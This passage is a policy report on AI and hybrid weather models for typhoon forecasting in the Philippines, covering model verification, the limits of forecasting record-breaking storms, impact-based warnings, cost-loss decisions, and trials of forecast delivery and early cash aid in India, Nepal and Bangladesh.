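Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains how the model predicts storm strength so well. Its developers trained it simultaneously on global weather and on experts' estimates of the position and winds of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it could learn from realistic peak winds as well as ERA5's, which are too weak. The company says the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The NHC's results support this for Atlantic tracks, since ECMWF's physics-based model had a two-day error of 121 kilometres.

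The model does this on a 28-kilometre grid, though meteorologists had thought good wind forecasts needed a much finer one. A smaller version with a 111-kilometre grid also performs well, and Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why. This is encouraging for FastNet, whose main grid is almost as coarse. The Met Office could also train FastNet on storm records, and it has already collaborated with Google DeepMind on the cyclone research. PAGASA can use Google DeepMind's model without waiting for that, because the company released the code and trained networks in August 2026. The smaller version runs in a free online notebook.

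Other AI models have not caught up to the same extent. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had smaller track errors than its physics-based model in 2025 but showed no skill at forecasting hurricane strength. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* attributes the poor strength forecasts to a bias towards weak storms.

In August 2026, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues presented a correction for AI forecasts of tropical cyclone winds in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. The corrected forecasts still underestimate the peak of some storms that strengthen quickly. *AIFS-TC* (2026), a paper on correcting AIFS in this way, describes the results as competitive with the best operational forecasts. A weather service that uses AIFS should therefore check whether its version includes the correction.

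### Evidence from the western Pacific

The NHC doesn't forecast for the western Pacific, so the 2025 table includes no typhoon that reached the Philippines. DeMaria and colleagues included western Pacific storms in their main test, but only as part of an average for the whole northern hemisphere.

Pu and colleagues give separate figures for twelve typhoons between 2020 and 2023. Five days ahead, the average track error was 272 kilometres for FuXi, 364 for a regional physics-based model and 382 for ECMWF's operational forecasts. Some of FuXi's large advantage may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They started FuXi from ERA5 rather than from live starting conditions. They also chose storms that lasted more than five days, and a dozen is a small sample. Their figures cover only track, not how well FuXi predicts a typhoon's winds.

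Annual figures like the NHC's would be more useful to PAGASA. The Typhoon Committee, an intergovernmental body that includes the Philippines, has an expert team on AI in cyclone forecasting, which wrote the committee's *Activity Report 2025*. That team would be well placed to run such a comparison.

The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* assesses its physics-based model's track and strength forecasts for a region that includes the North Pacific. The Met Office could also contribute by using this existing assessment to test whichever AI model it offers PAGASA and publishing both models' errors together.

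### Storms and temperatures beyond the record

Average scores don't measure how well an AI model will forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data. The model learns from a few decades of past weather, which include few of the strongest typhoons and none stronger than the record. If a record-breaking typhoon formed, the model might predict one only about as strong as the strongest in that data. It might also underestimate an unprecedented heatwave or cold spell. The equations in a physics-based model apply to storms of any strength, but its grid may be too coarse to show a storm's peak strength.

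AI models have underestimated typhoons only partly because their training data contain too few strong storms. In the 2023 test, the forecasts were also too weak for ordinary storms, which have many precedents. The idealised storm also weakened in a calculation that used no training data. Changes in training can correct the part of the problem that the shortage does not explain, and DeepMind's results suggest that they largely have.

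The 2025 Atlantic season was a hard test of the newer model. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the American scale, and only one earlier season had more. Storms' winds strengthened by at least 56 kilometres an hour within a day 23 times. Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica. This is encouraging evidence about rare storms, but the model was trained on a record of nearly 5,000 storms that includes many other very strong ones. The 2025 season therefore did not show how the model would handle a storm unlike any in that record.

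Google DeepMind has also increased its ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000. If a model gives an extreme outcome a 1 per cent chance, an ensemble of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of including it at least once, while an ensemble of 1,000 should include it about ten times. The larger ensemble helps forecasters see unlikely dangers, but not storms that the network cannot produce, because every member has the same limit.

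AI models can also forecast winds that are far too strong, since nothing in a purely statistical network rules out impossible weather. In the 2023 test, the older FourCastNet produced winds of more than 900 kilometres an hour in three forecasts for the western Pacific typhoons Mawar and Lan. No other model failed in this way. DeMaria and colleagues removed these forecasts from the scores because any forecaster would have spotted the fault. An error of 60 kilometres an hour is more dangerous because the forecast still looks plausible.

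Researchers can test whether a model can forecast unprecedented weather by removing the strongest cyclones from its training data and checking whether it still forecasts storms that strong, or by scoring it only where and when the weather broke a local record. The 2023 and 2025 comparisons did neither, so even DeepMind's good results do not justify relying on its model alone to forecast a record-breaking typhoon.

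### Steering a physics-based model with an AI forecast

A weather service can also combine the two kinds of model. In spectral nudging, a physics-based model calculates the weather as usual while a program pulls its largest patterns towards an AI forecast. The AI forecast improves the winds that steer a typhoon, and the physics-based model works out the core. In simplified form, the rule is

dX/dt = P − (X − A)/τ

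X is a large-scale feature of the physics-based forecast, such as the temperature over an area thousands of kilometres across. P is the rate of change given by the equations of physics, A is the AI model's value for the same feature, and τ sets how strongly the program pulls X toward A. At ECMWF, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues used a τ of 12 hours (*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, 2026). If the physics-based model is 2°C warmer than the AI forecast, the program cools it by about 0.17°C an hour at first. With no other changes, the difference would shrink to about 0.7°C after 12 hours.

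They applied this pull only to temperature and the rotation of the wind, and only to patterns more than 2,000 kilometres across. A typhoon's core is far smaller, so the physics-based model calculated it on a 9-kilometre grid without the pull. Because that model is usually better in the first few hours, the program increased the pull gradually over about half a day.

Polichtchouk and colleagues ran the hybrid daily from June 2024 to February 2026. In the tropics, its large-scale forecasts were as accurate as ordinary physics-based forecasts issued up to a day and a half later. It also made fewer very poor six-day forecasts, with the number over East Asia falling from twelve to five. For tropical cyclones, it cut track errors by up to about 50 kilometres, equivalent to gaining roughly 12 hours of lead time, while wind forecasts stayed about as accurate. AIFS predicted the tracks slightly better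 but made the storms too weak.

Simulating a storm realistically matters for forecasting surge as well as wind damage, because a sea model needs the storm's winds and pressure to be consistent with each other. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports on research that found AI models predict tracks well but produce storms with physical limitations. The hybrid kept the relationship between a storm's pressure and its winds close to that in the physics-based model.

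The researchers also scored the hybrid on unusual weather at weather stations in the northern hemisphere. For temperatures of at least 35°C or at most −10°C, its errors were up to 9 per cent smaller than the physics-based model's. For rain of at least 30 millimetres a day, it did up to 5 per cent better over hills and mountains in summer and slightly worse in winter, though the winter result was not statistically significant. Forecasts of strong winds improved a little at longer lead times. These results show that nudging did little harm to forecasts of fairly unusual weather. But many places pass 35°C every summer, and a wind counted as strong at 8 metres a second (about 29 kilometres an hour), so the results don't measure how well the hybrid would forecast record-breaking weather.

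The nudging added about 13 per cent to the computing needed for ECMWF's physics-based forecast. That is a small increase for ECMWF, but a service without a supercomputer could not run the global hybrid at all. PAGASA could still benefit from a hybrid run elsewhere. A detailed regional model takes the weather at its edges from a global forecast, and a hybrid could provide better steering winds without any change to PAGASA's own model.

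The Met Office has built a hybrid model by nudging its physics-based model towards an earlier version of ECMWF's AI model. PAGASA already uses the Met Office's physics-based system, so the hybrid may be a more practical British contribution to typhoon forecasting than FastNet.

### An international comparison

The Met Office has submitted forecasts from its hybrid to the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which the WMO supports. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of ten-day forecasts for 2024 from eleven institutions. The main set has 122 starting dates, three days apart. The project asked each institution to run its models twice, once from its own estimate of the atmosphere and once from ECMWF's. Comparing the two runs should show how much of a model's advantage comes from the model itself and how much from better starting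 conditions.

Typhoons can change a lot in three days, so a separate part of the project uses forecasts that start every day. Researchers use the same tracking programs to find cyclones in every model's forecasts, so that differences in method don't affect the scores. They also plan to study how the models handle weather at the extremes of their training data. Forecasters will judge rainfall maps without knowing which model made them.

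The first results mostly concern temperature at an altitude of about five kilometres. AI models based on GraphCast's design were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based model. But by day ten, every AI model had lost detail in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. The hybrids kept much more of this detail, and the Met Office's hybrid was close to ECMWF's physics-based model in accuracy.

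Once complete, WP-MIP should show which kind of model best predicted the tracks and structure of 2024's cyclones from the same starting conditions. It is less suited to testing forecasts of record-breaking weather, because one year contains few such events. The archive also has no ensembles, so researchers can't use it to check whether a forecast 10 per cent chance of a violent landfall was realistic. Developers will soon train new models on data from 2024, which would make the same test unfair.

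FastNet is not among the six AI models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues list, though the project accepts new contributions. If the Met Office intends to offer FastNet to the Philippines, submitting it would be an easy way to let outsiders compare it with other models. The paper's author affiliations include Malaysia's weather service but not PAGASA. The data is free to use, so Filipino scientists could choose the typhoons that matter to them and score the models themselves.

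### What a forecaster in Manila could rely on

PAGASA could now reasonably give a good AI model's track as much weight as the best physics-based model's, and should average the two. DeMaria and colleagues added their four AI models to one of the averages that the NHC uses and cut its five-day track error by 11 per cent. Forecasts usually take more than five years to improve by that much.

An average still needs an accurate margin of error. The NHC draws its forecast cone from circles sized to contain two-thirds of its recent track errors. For the Atlantic in 2026, the three-day circle has a radius of 176 kilometres. PAGASA would need to calculate its own radius from typhoons near the Philippines, because errors differ between oceans. A town 150 kilometres from the track predicted three days ahead may still need to prepare.

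DeepMind's cyclone model forecasts a storm's strength well enough to use beside a detailed physics-based model and the forecaster's own reading of satellite images. Raw winds from GraphCast or an uncorrected AIFS are not accurate enough for this. Agreement between AI models is poor evidence that their forecasts of strength are right. In the 2023 test, nearly all of their wind forecasts were too low, yet they differed from one another by less than half as much as those of four conventional models.

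For storm surge, PAGASA could take the track from an AI model or an average, but should take the winds from a source that has reliably forecast their strength. It should then run its sea model for several possible landfalls. For rain, it should use a model that has passed PAGASA's own tests against rain gauges.

If a credible physics-based forecast shows a typhoon stronger than any in the local record, a milder AI forecast is no reason to delay an evacuation. Experienced forecasters are also a useful second source. Between 2023 and 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts predicted more cases of rapid storm strengthening than the models its staff used, and scored better overall when false alarms were counted.

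## Turning a forecast into a warning that people act on

Several people have to act on a typhoon forecast before a family leaves its house. A forecaster compares the models, works out what damage the storm could do and issues a warning. A mayor or disaster officer decides whether to open the shelters, and each household then decides whether to go. An AI model can make the forecast more accurate and deliver it sooner, but people still have to assess the damage it could bring, issue the warning and decide how to respond.

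### From the forecast room to the household

Met Office forecasters compare output from several centres, including ECMWF and the American and German weather services, according to the Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?*. They also look for places where a forecast already differs from the observed weather, judge whether the difference will matter later, and adjust the forecast if it will.

Each step between a forecast and an evacuation uses up some of the lead time. Suppose a model shows a dangerous storm surge 36 hours ahead, and a town needs 20 hours to move everyone away from the shore. If the model's output takes six hours to arrive, the warning takes four hours to write and approve, and the mayor's office takes eight hours to respond, only 18 hours remain. A faster model that saved five hours would give the town enough time. The town could also have enough time if the mayor had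 agreed beforehand what to do at each level of warning, which would probably cost less than a faster model.

In western Nepal in October 2022, a flood forecast worked but cash aid reached households too late. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had a plan to pay households along the Karnali river if GloFAS, a European forecasting system, predicted a severe flood. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forecast crossed the threshold for payment on 8 October, one day before the river peaked. The payment system needed at least three days, and the first payments went out on the 11th. About 46 per cent of households received their money three days after the peak, and some waited more than two weeks.

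Forecasts often fail to reach the people who need them, and this failure is hard to notice. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that fewer than 10 per cent of farmers studied in Telangana, a state in southern India, said they received weather information from the government or its farm advisers. Most asked other farmers. A new forecasting model in the state capital would not have helped them unless its forecasts reached them.

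People can ignore a timely warning if they don't trust the forecast behind it. The Met Office surveyed more than 6,000 British adults about forecasts in general. Its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80 per cent would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40 per cent for AI forecasts. Much of the gap may be due to unfamiliarity. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of people didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1 per cent said the same of physics-based ones. Filipinos may feel quite differently, and PAGASA could find out cheaply with its own survey.

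Warnings can also work well. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96 per cent of people in the area knew about it and 97 per cent of those said they had done something in response, which is about 93 per cent of everyone in the area. But responding to heat can be as simple as drawing the curtains, which is much easier than leaving home before a typhoon. If a typhoon warning reached 80 per cent of a town, 70 per cent of those people believed it and 60 per cent of those who believed it had somewhere to go, only about a third of the town would move.

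### Warnings based on expected damage

A traditional warning gives the expected weather, such as winds of 120 kilometres an hour or 150 millimetres of rain, while an impact-based warning gives the likely consequences, such as flooded ground floors near the river or roads blocked until Friday. The same rain can call for different warnings, because a hundred millimetres might do little harm to flat farmland after a dry month but bring down a hillside settlement after a wet week.

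Since 2011, Met Office forecasters have set public warnings by judging how likely the weather is to cause disruption and how severe that disruption would be. The combination determines whether a warning is yellow, amber or red. A yellow warning can therefore mean that minor disruption is likely, or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. People have to read the text of the warning to find out which.

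To write such warnings, a weather service needs records of which streets flooded at which river level, where people live in weak houses, and which bridge the ambulances use. PAGASA would have to get much of this from local governments and from flood-mapping projects such as Project NOAH, because an AI weather model doesn't provide it. But a model that smooths out heavy rain or predicts typhoons that are too weak will lead forecasters to underestimate the damage, however good their maps are.

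Impact-based warnings are also harder to check. A rain gauge can show whether 150 millimetres fell. But if a forecaster warns that a flood will trap people in their homes and everyone leaves, the warning may look exaggerated because nobody was trapped. A weather service therefore has to check the weather and the damage separately, and ask people what they did.

Even good warnings prevent only part of the harm. The Met Office's *Annual report and accounts 2024 2025* says that British flood warnings avoid up to 10 per cent of flood damage. People can move cars, animals and furniture in a few hours, but their houses remain exposed to the flood.

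### When it pays to act

Suppose that a flood would cost a Philippine town 200 million pesos, and that sandbags, pumps and an early evacuation would prevent 20 million of it. The protection costs 2 million pesos whether or not the flood comes. If p is the chance of a flood, the town should act when

p × 20 million > 2 million

which is when p is more than 0.1, or 10 per cent. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. The 180 million pesos of damage that nobody can prevent does not affect the decision.

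With a threshold this low, acting on warnings can be worthwhile even if most are false alarms. Suppose 100 storms approach the town over many years and eight of them flood it. The old forecast gives an 8 per cent chance of flooding every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the town never acts because the chance is always below 10 per cent. A better forecast gives 20 of the storms a 30 per cent chance, and six of those cause floods. It gives the other 80 a 2.5 per cent chance, and two of those cause floods. With the better forecast, the town would act before six of the eight floods.

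| How the town decides | Times it acts | Floods it prepares for | False alarms | Cost of protection (pesos) | Preventable losses (pesos) | Total (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast, never acts | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 160 million | 160 million |
| Acts for every storm | 100 | 8 of 8 | 92 | 200 million | 0 | 200 million |
| Better forecast | 20 | 6 of 8 | 14 | 40 million | 40 million | 80 million |
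| Perfect forecast | 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 16 million | 0 | 16 million |

The better forecast halves the town's costs even though 14 of its 20 alarms are false. Those false alarms cost 28 million pesos. Preparing for one of the two missed floods would have saved 18 million after the cost of protection, as much as avoiding nine false alarms. A more accurate forecast adds value only if it changes what people do. Raising the stated chance of a flood from 40 to 60 per cent makes no difference to this town, which would act at either figure.

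The table leaves out the effect of false alarms on later warnings. If people tire of false alarms and only half respond, the same 2 million pesos might prevent a loss of only 10 million, which raises the threshold to 20 per cent. A mayor who warns too readily can therefore make later warnings less worthwhile. Overconfident models have the same effect. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* reports that most AI forecasts of the Indian monsoon's arrival gave probabilities higher than the observed frequencies. A town that trusted such figures would act when the true chance was below its threshold.

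The rule also wrongly assumes that a peso matters equally to everyone. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30 per cent chance that early rain will be followed by a dry spell. A farmer who would be ruined by a failed crop may wait, while a neighbour with a secure job elsewhere may plant. The paper proves that a well-calibrated probability, if people understand it, leads to better decisions than a yes or no based on the same forecast, because the forecaster cannot know each farmer's circumstances.

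This seems to conflict with what the Bangladeshi official told WISER's evaluators, that users want advice on what to do, but both can be right about different decisions. Farmers choosing when to plant can use a probability because they differ in land, savings and seed. Families on a beach facing a five-metre surge all need to leave, and a percentage would only slow them down, though the mayor who has to order buses for them needs it.

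### A trial with farmers in Telangana

*The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, provides the best evidence that farmers gain from a forecast. Their 2022 trial randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to three groups. In 100 villages, 497 households received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. In another 100, 495 households received nothing, and 248 households in the remaining 50 were offered insurance for comparison.

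The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, about 40 days before the rains. It predicted that the monsoon would start between 11 and 19 June, pause for about ten days, and then continue. Before and after the farmers heard the forecast, the researchers asked them what they expected, then returned after the harvest.

Farmers who heard the forecast moved their expectations 27 per cent closer to the predicted date than farmers in the comparison villages. Those who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted 22 per cent less land, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier planted 21 per cent more. Measuring only the average area planted might have shown almost no effect.

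Among everyone who received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent and a combined welfare index by 0.06 standard deviations. The gain is small, but J-PAL puts it at slightly more than half the effect of a large irrigation scheme, which costs far more. The evidence on profits is weaker because severe floods damaged many crops that year. Farmers who had been too optimistic earned $341 less after cutting back, and those who had been too pessimistic earned $493 more, but both estimates are imprecise.

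Lower profits don't prove that the forecast harmed the first group. They may have earned money elsewhere, and there is some evidence that more of them ran businesses outside farming. They may also have preferred a safer season. Aitken and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure whether farmers change their decisions, since one year's profits also depend so much on luck. Their argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast, so an evaluation has to test that too.

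The trial covered one season, in which the forecast was right. Checked against the past fifty years, the same method was right about 73 per cent of the time, so farmers who relied on it would be misled roughly one year in four. The average gain over many years would probably be smaller than the gain in 2022. Staff also visited each household, which no government could afford to do for a whole country.

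The trial compared a forecast with no forecast, and it took place before Google DeepMind published GraphCast, so it did not measure the added value of AI. Its results support paying for accurate forecasts that reach farmers, whatever kind of model produces them.

### Messages to 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states by text message. The forecasts combined ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM with a statistical model of what farmers could already work out for themselves.

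A farmer can see whether the rains have started, and this changes the chance that they will start in the coming week. Based on past years, the monsoon in one region has a 9 per cent chance of arriving in the week after 26 June, because it has usually arrived by then. If it still hasn't arrived by 26 June, the chance is 42 per cent. Aitken and colleagues used this second figure as their baseline because a forecast worse than the farmer's own estimate could do harm.

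Comparing the combined forecast with two baselines gives a rough estimate of what AI added. In tests on 2000 to 2024, its error score for the week ahead was about 25 per cent lower than that of the fixed historical record, and about 15 per cent lower than that of the farmers' baseline, which also accounts for the rains not having started yet. So a good part of the apparent gain came from noticing that the rains were late, which needs no AI. The rest came from the AI models, and it shrank with lead time but lasted for four weeks. Beyond one week, the AI models on their own did not consistently beat the farmers' baseline.

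AI and physics-based models performed similarly at predicting the monsoon's arrival. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* found that most of the models tested, including ECMWF's physics-based one, were about two days more accurate than the historical average up to 15 days ahead, though no model was best everywhere. AI's main advantage was that researchers could quickly rerun the same model over decades of past seasons to test and correct it.

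Some messages came too late. In seven of the grid squares, each about 200 kilometres across, the rains began before the ministry had sent any forecast. In five more, one message went out one to three days after the rains had started. Aitken and colleagues left these forecasts out of their accuracy scores, which is reasonable for judging a model but makes the service look better than it was for farmers.

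The evidence on what farmers did is encouraging but limited. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports that 31 to 52 per cent of farmers in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had changed their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, and people often give a government caller the answer they think the caller wants. The ministry nevertheless planned to expand the programme in 2026.

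A better-designed follow-up was in Odisha, in eastern India. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes how the non-profit sent recorded voice calls as well as texts to farmers in 57 randomly chosen areas, and only texts in 61 others. It then surveyed 2,058 farmers about what they remembered, understood and planted. The results do not appear to be public yet. They should show whether a voice call helps people who can't easily read a text, but not how much the forecast itself helped, because both groups received it.

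### Aid paid before a flood

Governments and charities can also act on a forecast by sending money before people ask for it. Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025) describes a two-stage process in that country. Ten days before the expected flood peak, a GloFAS forecast prompts staff to prepare. About five days before the peak, the payments go ahead if the national flood centre expects the Jamuna river to rise 0.85 metres above its danger level at the Bahadurabad gauge.

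Christian and colleagues tested whether early payment makes a difference. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either within days of the flood or at least a month later. Households received about $115 each in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. The first survey took place before the later groups had been paid and covered 2,212 households in Nepal and 4,721 in Bangladesh.

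The early money helped people through the worst weeks. Across both countries, households paid early scored 2.4 per cent higher than those paid later on a measure of how well they were eating, and 6.8 per cent lower on an index of how often they skipped meals or took similar measures. They were also less anxious and more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh they had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more. The differences largely disappeared once the other households had received the same amount of aid, but those paid early were no worse off.

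These effects are modest and measure the value of fast cash more than that of forecasts. In Nepal the money arrived after the flood peaked, and in Bangladesh it arrived only two days before the peak. Both groups had received flood warnings, so the trial does not show what the warnings achieved. Paying before the water rises may matter in ways the surveys did not capture. CSAE, a research centre at the University of Oxford, studied an earlier payment during Bangladesh's 2020 floods that helped people move their families and livestock.

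The trial also avoided the main risk of acting early, which is paying people who are never flooded. The researchers chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, and severe floods followed in both countries. WFP warns that early aid can be less accurately targeted. If half of all payments followed false alarms, Bangladesh would spend $82 for each flooded household it helped, though poor families that stayed dry would still benefit.

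Neither country's payments depended on an AI weather model, but a better one could help if its forecasts crossed the threshold sooner without more false alarms. If the trigger in Nepal had come three days earlier, the first payments could have gone out the day before the peak. Preparing the payments in advance might have had much the same effect.

### What forecasters have to learn

The Met Office expects to keep people in charge of its warnings. In a 2026 article on its use of AI, it called expert human interpretation "indispensable" and said meteorologists would check the models' output, assess the uncertainty and give clear guidance. It also warned that AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events. The Met Office employs forecasters, so it has a reason to say they are needed, but the American hurricane results support its view, since forecasters there have recently predicted rapid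 strengthening better than their models did.

The Met Office's own staff are retraining, and its *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?* describes courses in data science and AI, which forecasters need to spot and correct a model's biases. Forecasters in Manila would need the same training, taught with Philippine storms. They should know that a model trained on squared error will usually underpredict the heaviest rain, and that several AI models can agree because they were trained on the same data.

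The best exercise is probably to replay past typhoons, with the forecasts arriving in their original order. At each stage, trainees would decide whether to warn and write any warning within a time limit. Some cases should be ones in which the AI model failed. Mayors and disaster officers should take part because they decide how to respond to a warning, and Servando has said that local governments have not been trained.

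A forecaster has good reason to overrule a model when satellite images or station readings contradict it, when it has a known fault in that kind of weather, or when its output is physically impossible. An unusual forecast alone is a poor reason, because record-breaking storms always seem unusual. In the town's example, a missed flood cost nine times as much as a false alarm, which suggests that forecasters should be more careful about lowering a warning than raising one. The service should save both the model's forecast and the forecaster's version and score them each season. If forecasters' changes make forecasts of ordinary rain worse, they should leave those forecasts unchanged and spend the time on dangerous weather.

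### Who answers for a missed warning

The public will hold PAGASA responsible for a missed typhoon, whoever built the model. PAGASA therefore needs the authority to make the final decision on every warning and to stop using a model without UK approval. The supplier should be responsible for disclosing known faults, delivering data on time and giving notice before making any changes. Once a warning is issued, local officials should be accountable for how they respond to it.

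Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, says in the Met Office's *'AI enables collaboration at a deeper level'* that AI forecasts must be "verified, transparent and demonstrably fit for purpose" before anyone uses them operationally. Dale was talking about British forecasts, but a lower standard for a model sent abroad would be hard to defend.

A single miss doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake. If a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of a flood, a town that acts only at 10 per cent or above will rightly do nothing, and about one time in 20 the flood will come. To tell bad luck from a mistake, an inquiry needs a long record of earlier forecasts and a log of which forecasts had arrived, what the forecaster decided and when the mayor was told. Without these records, forecasters will probably protect themselves by issuing warnings even when the risk is low.

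### When an app disagrees

Many people will see a private forecast before an official one. A weather app can show hourly rain for any village, often without a forecaster having looked at it, and this detail can mislead. The BBC reports that the Met Office's UK-wide model can map weather down to about 3 kilometres across, and that smaller features, such as a patch of fog, remain hard to predict. The Philippines has sparser measurements and more thunderstorms than the UK.

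Suppose PAGASA warns of 150 millimetres of rain and an app shows 20. Some people will believe the app because that is more convenient, and its forecast might be the better one. But a town can't coordinate an evacuation if each person chooses which forecast to follow, and the app's owner won't have to explain any deaths if its forecast is wrong.

WMO has long held that each country should have one official voice for severe weather warnings, normally its national weather service. A country can do this by letting anyone publish a forecast but reserving official warning levels and evacuation advice for the authorities. This is more workable than banning other forecasts, which would be nearly impossible to enforce and would deprive people of some good ones. Governments could also require large apps to show official warnings above their own forecasts. The Common Alerting Protocol already provides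 a standard computer format for sharing these warnings.

Britain has done something similar by agreement, with the BBC's app now carrying Met Office warnings. In *How Met Office weather and climate intelligence powers government and industry*, Calder says that consistent information from the BBC and the Met Office helps counter misinformation. PAGASA could ask Google and Weathernews, which already supply it with forecasts, to carry its warnings in the same way.

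Legal authority won't persuade people who think the official forecast is worse than the one in a popular app. PAGASA has to issue updates quickly enough that its warning isn't hours older than the app's forecast, and publish how often its warnings have been right. When a popular app forecasts much milder weather, PAGASA should say so publicly and explain why it disagrees, before people have to choose between the two.
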